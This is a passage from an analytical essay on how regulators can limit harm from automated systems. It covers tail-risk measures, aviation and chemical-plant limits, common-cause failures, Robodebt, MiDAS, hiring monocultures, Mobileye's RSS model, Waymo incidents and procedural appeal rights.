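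VaR also depends heavily on the exact percentage when losses jump from small to large. B's VaR is 48 at 98.9% and more than 2,000 at 99.1%, so a developer free to set the percentage could pick whichever result it preferred. CVaR rises only from about 1,850 to about 2,030 over the same range. When a single outcome straddles the boundary of the tail, CVaR includes just enough of that outcome's probability to fill the tail, as Sarykalin and colleagues explain. If the chance of a faulty update were 0.5%, the worst 1% of years would be half years with a faulty update and half the worst ordinary years, averaging about 1,040 harms.

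VaR can also mislead a regulator that approves systems one at a time, because the VaR of a combination can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose two independent systems each have a 4% yearly chance of causing 1,000 harms and otherwise cause none. Each has a 95% VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so their combined 95% VaR is 1,000. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of a combination is never greater than the sum of the separate CVaRs. In this example, the 95% CVaR is 800 for each system and 1,032 for the two together.

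A regulator could therefore set one limit on average harm and another on CVaR, here the mean harm in the worst 1% of years. If the limits were 60 harms a year on average and 200 in the worst 1% of years, A would pass and B would fail. The regulator could not derive the figure of 200 from the mathematics, because it depends on how much ordinary safety people would give up to avoid a disaster.

### Limits that tighten as severity rises

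CVaR reduces the whole tail to one number. Regulators of chemical plants and aircraft have instead set different limits for accidents of different sizes.

For chemical plants, the usual tool is the F–N curve, which shows the expected frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed one point on such a curve, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based the limit on industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

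To extend that point into a line, someone has to decide how quickly the tolerated frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, used a slope of −1, so accidents with ten times as many deaths had to be ten times rarer. The limit for 500 or more deaths would then be 1 in 50,000 a year, compared with 1 in 500,000 for a slope of −2. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* explains that a steep line builds in an aversion to accidents with many victims and favours designs less capable of causing them. It also notes that regulators around the world draw their lines in very different places.

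A regulator of automated decisions could use a line of the same shape as HSE's but would have to set it at different frequencies. Extending the line with a slope of −1 to a single death would set the limit at one fatal accident a century. A chemical works may be able to meet that limit, but no national taxi fleet could, with or without drivers. HSE warned that its criterion applied directly only to major industrial installations.

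Aviation limits each kind of failure separately. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the American aviation regulator for makers of large aircraft, sets these limits:

| Severity | Possible effect on passengers | Highest tolerated probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
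| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A catastrophic failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have about a 9% chance of happening to any of them. But the limit applies to each possible failure separately, so if 100 different catastrophic failures were exactly at the limit, we would expect about nine crashes.

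The FAA began using these figures in 1982, as aircraft acquired more systems whose failure could destroy the plane. It treats a calculated probability as only part of the evidence, because it depends on uncertain data and assumptions. This caution applies even more to AI. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that one in a billion is a useful analogy for work on advanced AI but not a target, because researchers lack data on how often such systems fail, do not know all the ways they can fail, and cannot assume that conditions will stay the same.

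Navaie proposes instead that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible failures become more severe and harder to reverse. A benefits agency could apply this without using any figure as small as one in a billion. A few hundred sample cases may be enough to approve software that chooses when to send reminder letters, but software that can stop everyone's payments on the same day needs much stronger evidence.

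### Whether one disaster is worse than many accidents

Under a steep F–N line, one accident that kills 100 people counts as worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. Many people agree with that ranking, but it is hard to justify to the 100 people who die separately, because they and their families lose as much as those in the single accident.

The preference can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety measures. The first prevents an accident that would kill 100 people once a century, so it saves an average of one life a year. The second prevents three separate deaths every two years. If the government gave double weight to deaths in disasters, it would choose the first measure, and on average one more person would die every two years. In its now-withdrawn guidance, HSE moved away from such weights. It noted that research had questioned them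 and preferred to judge risks by the expected number of deaths.

Large accidents can make each victim's situation worse, which is a better reason to worry about disasters than the number of people harmed at once. A hospital that could treat 60 crash victims over a month may lose some of them if they all arrive in an hour. A tribunal that hears 200 benefit appeals a month needs ten months to hear 2,000, so the last families in the queue go without money for much longer than they would after an ordinary mistake. A disaster may also cause the public to reject a system that was preventing harm, as Kalra feared would happen with automated cars.

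A regulator can count these effects directly by assigning a higher severity to a wrongly stopped payment that takes ten months to restore. Adding a general penalty for large accidents would then count the same harm twice. A separate limit on rare, severe failures may still be justified, because estimates of rare disasters are much less reliable than estimates of everyday errors. B's average of 50, for example, depends on a 1% figure that could easily be wrong.

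Simultaneous mistakes are sometimes easier to correct. Once an agency knows that a rule was faulty, it can search its records for everyone the rule affected and repay them. It has no such way to find 2,000 people whom officials misjudged for different reasons. This is an advantage of software for decisions about money, as long as somebody notices the fault, but it doesn't help people who have died because of a mistake.

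### One fault in every copy

Common-cause failures, like B's faulty update, matter even when they leave the average number of failures unchanged. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in the road on a given day. If the cars stop independently, an average of one stops per day, and the chance that ten or more stop on the same day is about 1 in 10 million. If they all stop because of a shared fault that appears on one day in 1,000, the average is still one per day, but all 1,000 cars block the streets on the day the fault appears.

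Koopman and Widen observed that giving every car the same computer driver lets the whole fleet learn from one car's mistake, but also means that the whole fleet can make the same mistake. They listed power cuts, overloaded mobile networks and faulty software updates as events that could affect hundreds of cars at once. They also warned that such events could invalidate safety forecasts, which often assume that failures are random and independent.

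On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm this. There were so many requests at once that the responses were delayed. Each car could have handled a single dark junction with a little help, but they all depended on the same remote staff.

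Engineers usually protect against failures by adding a backup. Suppose a main system and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the aviation limit. Now suppose that one failure of the main system in 1,000 also disables the backup, perhaps because they share a power supply. Both then fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows. The FAA therefore treats any group of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. It requires that no single failure be catastrophic and tells designers to assume that each one will happen, however improbable.

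The same reasoning casts doubt on the common practice of checking a language model with a second copy of itself. The second copy can catch some of the first copy's slips, but it will probably have the same gaps in medical knowledge. A pharmacist who reviews a sample of prescriptions is slower and may be less accurate overall, but she is more likely to notice mistakes that both copies would miss.

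Software can also cause harm faster than people can react. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software with an error that reactivated old, unused code. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes and never recovered its independence. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the case to illustrate this formula:

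expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm

Better testing reduces the first term. The second depends on whether anyone can stop the system before its error takes effect. Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations spend too little on this. If Knight's losses had accumulated evenly, a switch that stopped trading after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million.

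Srivastava and Sah's estimate that the failure had a 98% chance of happening is much less convincing. They get this figure by treating the loss that occurred as if it were the average loss, but we can't tell from one accident how often similar installations fail. The formula is still useful because it separates the chance of a fault from the chance that the fault hurts anyone.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

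The best-known mass failures in public benefits came from simple rules, without machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme checked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported each fortnight with a yearly total from the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the scheme's software divided the yearly total by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

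A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. The calculation would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. She would then appear to owe the government money, even though she had reported her income correctly.

In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

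Robodebt's software did what officials wanted it to do, so a test for programming errors would have found nothing wrong. The wrong debts had a common cause, an assumption about income that was false for anyone with irregular work. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that calculating debts this way might be unlawful, and acting on their advice would have prevented hundreds of thousands of errors.

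Michigan made a similar mistake with its unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, which began operating in October 2013. MiDAS could find claimants guilty of fraud without any official looking at their cases. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period. It also sent people questionnaires and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The state could then demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. When Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own, it concluded that 93% were wrong.

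That comes to about 20,900 false findings. The figure covers only accusations of fraud, not other decisions about unemployment pay, and most claimants were never accused. An agency that handled a million claims and made 20,900 false accusations could truthfully report that it was right about 98% of the time. To detect a failure like this, an agency has to check the accuracy of its most damaging decisions separately.

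In both cases the harm also lasted for years. Many people complained, but an official who sees one complaint at a time may think each is an isolated error. An agency could automatically suspend a rule once similar complaints about it reach a set number. Some suspensions would be unnecessary, but a short delay in collecting debts does much less harm than wrongly collecting them from hundreds of thousands of people.

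### When many firms use the same model

Separate organisations can share a fault if they buy their software from the same supplier. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. If one employer's software underrates a job applicant, the applicant can normally try elsewhere, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same software.

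In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed theoretically that a hiring algorithm can lead to worse hiring overall when every firm uses it, even if it is more accurate than any one firm's own judgement. When two firms share an assessment, the second adds no new information, so it can't recognise a good candidate whom the first overlooked.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied records of about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the American company pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. Pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

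Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. If every job had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the comparison using each job's own rejection rate and still found that repeated rejection was more common than chance would predict. One reason is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against her throughout that time.

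The researchers then reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, repeated rejection was about as common as it would have been if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess repeated rejection in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single supplier.

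This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in ability and experience. Even independent employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The pymetrics data show that some people were rejected everywhere they applied, but not how many of them would have done better if employers had used a variety of suppliers.

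Bommasani and colleagues also asked pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. But people apply for only a small share of jobs. When the researchers sampled from the jobs that similar applicants had sought, an applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

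Language models could extend the problem to employers that have no supplier in common. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten models from different companies a job advertisement and two invented candidates, and asked which one to interview. They tested each model before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. The share of candidates rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. The latter figure ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups, mainly because the models had become less favourable to older people.

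Some of this agreement is desirable. Post-training made the models better at matching candidates' skills and degrees to the job, and good recruiters would also agree more often than bad ones. The test also forced each model to reject one of two candidates, while a real employer could interview both, so 17.3% is not an estimate of how many people would be shut out of work. The models were fairly small and anyone can download them; larger commercial models may agree more or less often. The result does show that models from ten different companies do not necessarily make independent decisions.

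Mixing suppliers may still help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used language models, applicants were somewhat more likely to be rejected by every firm if all the firms used models from one company, or all used the latest models, than if they chose models at random. The simulation did not account for whether the rejected applicants were suitable for the jobs.

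Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that critics exaggerate the danger (Hedden and Raghavan, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that if there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people will be unemployed whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even with a shared algorithm, a candidate rejected by one firm may be hired by another, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available to the second. A shared algorithm may even make discrimination easier to find and correct, since investigators have only one system to examine.

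Their argument about numbers is right for a fixed number of jobs, but it does not apply to every decision. Lenders, for example, do not have a fixed number of loans to give out. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 20% of the people who would repay. If their errors are independent, all five reject about 0.03% of those people. If they use the same model, all five reject the same 20%. Each lender has the same error rate in both cases, so a regulator who examined them one at a time would find no difference.

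Even when the number of jobs is fixed, it matters whether the same people are unemployed every year. If the 100 candidates compete for the 90 jobs again each year, a shared, unchanging ranking always leaves out the same ten. If the rankings varied from year to year, each person might be out of work one year in ten. Average unemployment is 10% either way, but ten years without work does far more damage than one. In practice the difference would be smaller, because separate algorithms would also tend to favour the same strong candidates.

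If one model were much better than the rest, requiring firms to use different models would force some of them to use a worse one. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one, which could preserve the benefit of having different assessments, although they are unsure whether this is practical. For loans and jobs, a less drastic protection would be to let rejected applicants ask for a second assessment by a person or by a model from another developer. The regulator would need to test whether the second assessment differed from the first often enough to be useful.

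### When nobody has seen the tail

The calculations for system B assumed that the chance of a faulty update was 1%, but in practice nobody would know the true figure. A regulator that watched B for 20 years would have an 82% chance of never seeing a faulty update. In that case, the worst year on record would have had about 40 harms, and B would look safer than A by every measure, including a CVaR calculated from the records.

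The true chance could also be much higher than 1%. At 3.5%, B would cause an average of 100 harms a year, as many as the people it replaced, yet it would still have about an even chance of going 20 years without a faulty update. A developer could then honestly report two decades of excellent results for a system that had no advantage over people. Statisticians can calculate how much a clean record proves, but it usually proves very little about rare events.

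Sarykalin and colleagues acknowledge that CVaR describes extreme losses well only if the estimates of them are accurate. When the estimates are poor, VaR can be more reliable because it leaves out the most extreme losses. Leaving them out may be sensible for an investor with many small holdings, but a safety regulator has to account for the disaster it is trying to prevent. The regulator should therefore treat any CVaR figure as a range and check whether its decision changes when the assumed chance of failure is five or ten times higher.

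Developers can learn something about rare, severe failures without waiting for one to happen. They can simulate a network outage, check how often past updates had to be withdrawn, or install a deliberately faulty update in a test version and measure how long staff take to notice. These exercises only cover failures that someone has thought of. A benefits agency might test for lost data and overloaded servers but never ask whether averaging people's incomes is lawful.

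The most dependable protection is to limit how much harm one fault can do, because this does not require knowing how likely the fault is. Suppose B's developer must use each new update on only 5% of cases until officials have checked the results. A faulty update would then cause about 100 extra harms instead of 2,000. Even if one arrived in 10% of years, B would average 40 harms a year, fewer than A, and about 130 in a bad year. This comes close to a worst-case guarantee, a promise that a stated outcome cannot occur as long as stated assumptions hold. The main assumption is that officials would recognise the fault during the trial. They might not, given that Robodebt continued for four years.

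## Worst-case guarantees and conduct that is never allowed

Expected harm averages over every outcome, and CVaR averages over the worst few. Other standards do not average. Some are based on the worst thing a system could do, and others forbid particular acts, however good the system's record is otherwise.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

The minimax rule is to find the worst outcome that each system could produce, then choose the system whose worst outcome is least bad. If L(s, o) is the loss when system s leads to outcome o, the rule picks the system with the lowest value of

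max L(s, o), over all possible outcomes o

Minimax does not use probabilities, which helps when nobody can estimate them. For example, it favours trying a software update on 5% of cases before applying it to all of them, whether the chance of a fault is 1% or 10%. This is sensible because a short trial has little downside.

Ignoring probability can also make minimax absurd. Suppose one system causes 30 harms in nearly every year but could cause 2,000 in a very bad one, while another causes 1,999 every year. Minimax selects the second. Taken literally, it cannot distinguish between most systems, because any system that makes a million decisions could conceivably get all of them wrong, and so could the people it replaces. Someone has to exclude outcomes that are too unlikely to matter, which requires the probabilities that the rule was supposed to avoid.

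For a car, the worst case is usually that every other driver does something dangerous. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a busy highway with other cars on all sides. The car can't guarantee that none of them will hit it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the parking lot.

### A guarantee that depends on assumptions

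Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a narrower guarantee, that an automated car will never cause a crash as long as other road users stay within stated limits. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

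For the first rule, they calculated the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)}

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
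- b_max is the hardest braking that the front car might apply.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². If the front car brakes suddenly, the rear car travels 7.75 metres and speeds up to 16 m/s before it responds. It then needs another 32 metres to stop, for a total of 39.75 metres. The front car stops in about 14 metres, so the gap must be at least 26 metres.

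When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it does, it cannot hit the front car before the gap is safe again. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this result in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

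A correct proof can still rest on an assumption that a user overlooks. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that the formula compares only where the cars come to rest, which is not enough if the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at only 2 m/s². With the same response time and no acceleration, the formula gives a gap of 10 metres. At that distance, the rear car would hit the front one while both were still moving. It needs a gap of just over 15 metres. The paper adds a second formula for such cases.

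### What the guarantee leaves out

RSS specifies how a car should behave around the things it has detected. As *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) acknowledges, sensing failures could still cause a crash even if all the model's other assumptions held. A car that has not detected a pedestrian cannot keep a safe distance from her. Mobileye addresses this separately, by using at least two independent sensing systems and testing them on recorded data. Its complete safety claim therefore rests partly on proof and partly on statistics, and the statistical part is weaker if fog or glare can make the sensing systems fail at the same time.

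*VLM-CASE* (2026) adds extra following distance when visibility is poor:

extra distance = (d₀ + τ v)(1 − o)^α

Here v is the car's speed and o is how well it can see ahead, from 0 to 1. The constants d₀, τ and α determine how quickly the margin grows. If d₀ is 2 metres, τ is 0.5 seconds and α is 1, a car at 15 m/s with o at 0.75 would add about 2.4 metres to its margin. The extra distance helps if the car misjudges where something is, but not if it hasn't detected the object at all.

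People hidden from view pose a different problem. In the Santa Monica crash, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. Waymo says its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. The RSS rule about limited visibility is meant for such places, but applying it requires deciding what might be behind each parked car. Koopman and his co-authors point out that traffic would never move if cars assumed a child was about to run out from behind every parked car.

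They also list physical events that would break the assumptions. A boulder could stop the car ahead faster than its brakes can, the road could ice over halfway through a stop, or another car could cut in too close. A developer can protect against some of these by making the assumptions more pessimistic, but the gaps soon become impractical. For the two cars at 15 m/s:

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
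|---|---|
| As in the original example | 26 m |
| The car ahead could stop instantly | 40 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 1 m/s², because of ice | 122 m |
| Both | 136 m |

Koopman and colleagues calculated that safe gaps between cars travelling at 25 m/s (about 56 mph) ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car could brake. A car that always kept the longest gap would be useless on a dry summer road, but a shorter gap would void the guarantee on ice. They recommended dividing the operating domain into many small parts, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, and proving a safe distance for each. The car may still misidentify which part it is in. A developer can test for this separately, but any such error would void the proof.

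Guarantees are often easier to make for software that works on records. A benefits agency could block its system from cutting any payment by more than 10% without an official's approval. The block would hold however badly the system misjudged a claim, as long as every payment was checked against the limit. A pharmacy could likewise block renewals of any drug on a patient's allergy list, but that guarantee assumes the list is complete. Refusing every renewal where the list might be incomplete would be the equivalent of the 727-metre following distance, and many patients would go without medicine they need.

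### The duty of care

RSS is an attempt to express a legal duty in mathematics. Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Koopman and Widen would apply that duty directly to a car's driving software, which they call the computer driver. The software would be negligent whenever a human driver would be negligent for doing the same thing in the same conditions, and the manufacturer would be responsible.

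Koopman and Widen give the example of a man asleep in his car, in a reclining seat that the manufacturer provided for sleeping. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crossing, and the police arrest the man. Under their proposal, the manufacturer would be held responsible for the death instead. American courts often treat a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse as automatically negligent, so the pedestrian's family could cite the red-light violation without proving a defect in the software. Koopman and Widen would still allow claims for defective products, but they consider ordinary negligence claims quicker and cheaper for routine crashes.

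The manufacturer could not defend a careless act by saying that its software had halved road deaths, just as a human driver's clean record is no defence. A conduct rule is much easier to enforce than a limit on average harm, because one video of a car running a red light is enough to show a violation. A developer can lobby to change a traffic law it thinks is too strict, but Koopman and Widen would not let it design a car to break that law in the meantime. They cite a recall of Tesla cars that did not stop completely at stop signs.

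Koopman and Widen also want developers' cars to do better than human drivers on total crashes, not only on crashes where the car is at fault. They describe a robotaxi fleet that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human drivers, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The drivers behind are legally at fault every time, but the robotaxis have still made the road more dangerous. The RSS guarantee covers only crashes where the car is at fault.

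Britain's draft principles describe careful driving as a list of behaviours, and Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that American officials plan to test similar abilities.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a self-driving Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and that similar earlier incidents were likely.

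Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. A sensible rule against blocking buses had overridden the more important rule to stay stopped for school buses, so anyone who writes a list of conduct rules also has to rank them.

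Waymo updated the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, and that it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

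The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one from 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

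Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus. This gives some support to Waymo's view that human drivers are a low standard to beat here, but none of those drivers could have avoided a fine by arguing that the others had also passed it. An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that regulators should specify which actions a remote worker can authorise. In this case, a rule could have required the car to wait until its own cameras showed that the stop arms had retracted. Such a rule would occasionally make a car wait a long time behind a bus with a broken arm.

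In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the conduct was harmless. If one illegal pass in 100 hit a child, 23 passes would still have about a 79% chance of hitting nobody. A regulator who waited for injuries would have learned of the fault much later than one who counted violations.

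### Construction zones and emergency crews

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began resuming freeway service with updated software on 25 June.

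On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 so officers could clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers had to block it with their vehicles. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

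The California DMV barred Waymo from freeways because its cars kept entering places where people were working on foot, even after a recall that was supposed to prevent it. The incidents on Route 101 injured nobody, and Waymo's average performance was good at the time. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

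NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July about vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this unacceptable and rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases". It added that people who obstruct emergency crews can be fined or jailed. The letter does not give an incident rate or a comparison with how often human drivers obstruct crews. A rule against such conduct does not need either figure, but a regulator would want both to judge how urgent the problem was.

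### Notice, reasons and a real appeal

For decisions about money, work and benefits, the closest equivalent to the duty of care is a set of procedural rights. A simple version requires any system that decides against someone to notify her, give reasons and offer an appeal that could change the result. An agency that is right 98% of the time still breaks this rule if it cuts off one claimant's benefits without an explanation.

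European law contains much of this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as it usually would for a benefits agency, Article 22 requires suitable safeguards but does not list them, so claimants' protection depends on how well legislators wrote that law.

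Courts have had to prevent organisations from avoiding these rights on technicalities:

- In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a credit score on which lenders relied heavily. Otherwise, the agency could have said that it only calculated a number, and the lender that it did not know how.
- In the same year, an Amsterdam appeal court considered Uber's decisions to block drivers whom it suspected of fraud. It found that the company's employees had played little more than a symbolic part in them, so the decisions still counted as automated.
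- In 2025, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough.

American law reached a similar position on welfare long before AI. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients notice, reasons and a hearing before ending their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed disability payments to stop before a full hearing, after weighing the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government. Even a procedural right can therefore depend partly on costs and benefits, though courts weigh these for a whole type of decision rather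 than for each claimant.

Michigan's MiDAS system shows why a procedure must be fair in substance as well as form. It sent people questionnaires, but silence could count as evidence of fraud. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for the violation of their right to due process. An agency can check its appeals process by estimating how many appeals should succeed. If a system decides 60 claims in 1,000 wrongly and a third of those claimants appeal, about 20 appeals should succeed. If none do, the reviewers are probably confirming the software's decisions.

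Some decisions have to take effect before the affected person gets notice. A bank that suspects a thief is emptying a customer's account has to freeze the account first and explain afterwards. The rule can allow a short protective measure like this if the bank explains promptly and the freeze ends unless a person confirms it.

### When a ban raises total harm

Like any binding constraint, a ban on a particular error can cause more harm than it prevents. If a regulator withdrew the system with 50 serious harms a year so that it could be repaired over six months, about 25 more people would suffer serious harm, and the withdrawal might prevent two or three instances of the error.

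A suspension causes far fewer additional harms if the regulator withdraws the system only from the kind of case in which the error occurs. If those cases are a tenth of the total and otherwise typical, a six-month suspension causes about 2.5 additional harms. California's order was limited in this way, since Waymo's cars could still use ordinary streets. Some passengers will now make freeway journeys with human drivers, who may be more likely to crash. But Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways only in 2025 and has suspended the service more than once since, so its overall crash record is poor evidence of how many crashes the order will cause.

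Koopman and Widen reply that even if total deaths fall, people will not accept deaths from flagrant violations that they would not excuse in a competent driver. They also think the public will object to any pattern of harm that a developer could have prevented at reasonable cost. A stop arm is large and red, and the law on it is clear, but these errors may not be easy for software to avoid, since investigators still had violations to examine after both of Waymo's recalls. That is also a reason for concern, because when a fault returns after a developer believes it has fixed it, the developer's other predictions about the system deserve less confidence, including those about dangers nobody has yet seen.

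The argument from trust is harder to test. NHTSA told developers that the public's trust has to be earned, and Koopman and Widen predict that companies that rely on net risk alone will lose it. If they are right, tolerating flagrant errors could delay a system that saves lives, so banning them might reduce total harm in the long run. Trust is a weaker reason in public benefits, because claimants have to deal with the agency whether they trust it or not. A better argument there is that someone who loses her income without an explanation cannot show that the decision was wrong.

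A few bans raise total harm even when the developer fully complies. Koopman and Widen suggest that once a crash is unavoidable, a car should not steer towards anyone who was not already in danger. It could not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They accept that this may not minimise deaths, and defend it as a simple rule to use until people agree on a better one. Since such dilemmas should be rare, the rule would probably cause few extra deaths, and pedestrians would know that no car was designed to sacrifice them for its passengers.

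## Protecting groups who could be made worse off

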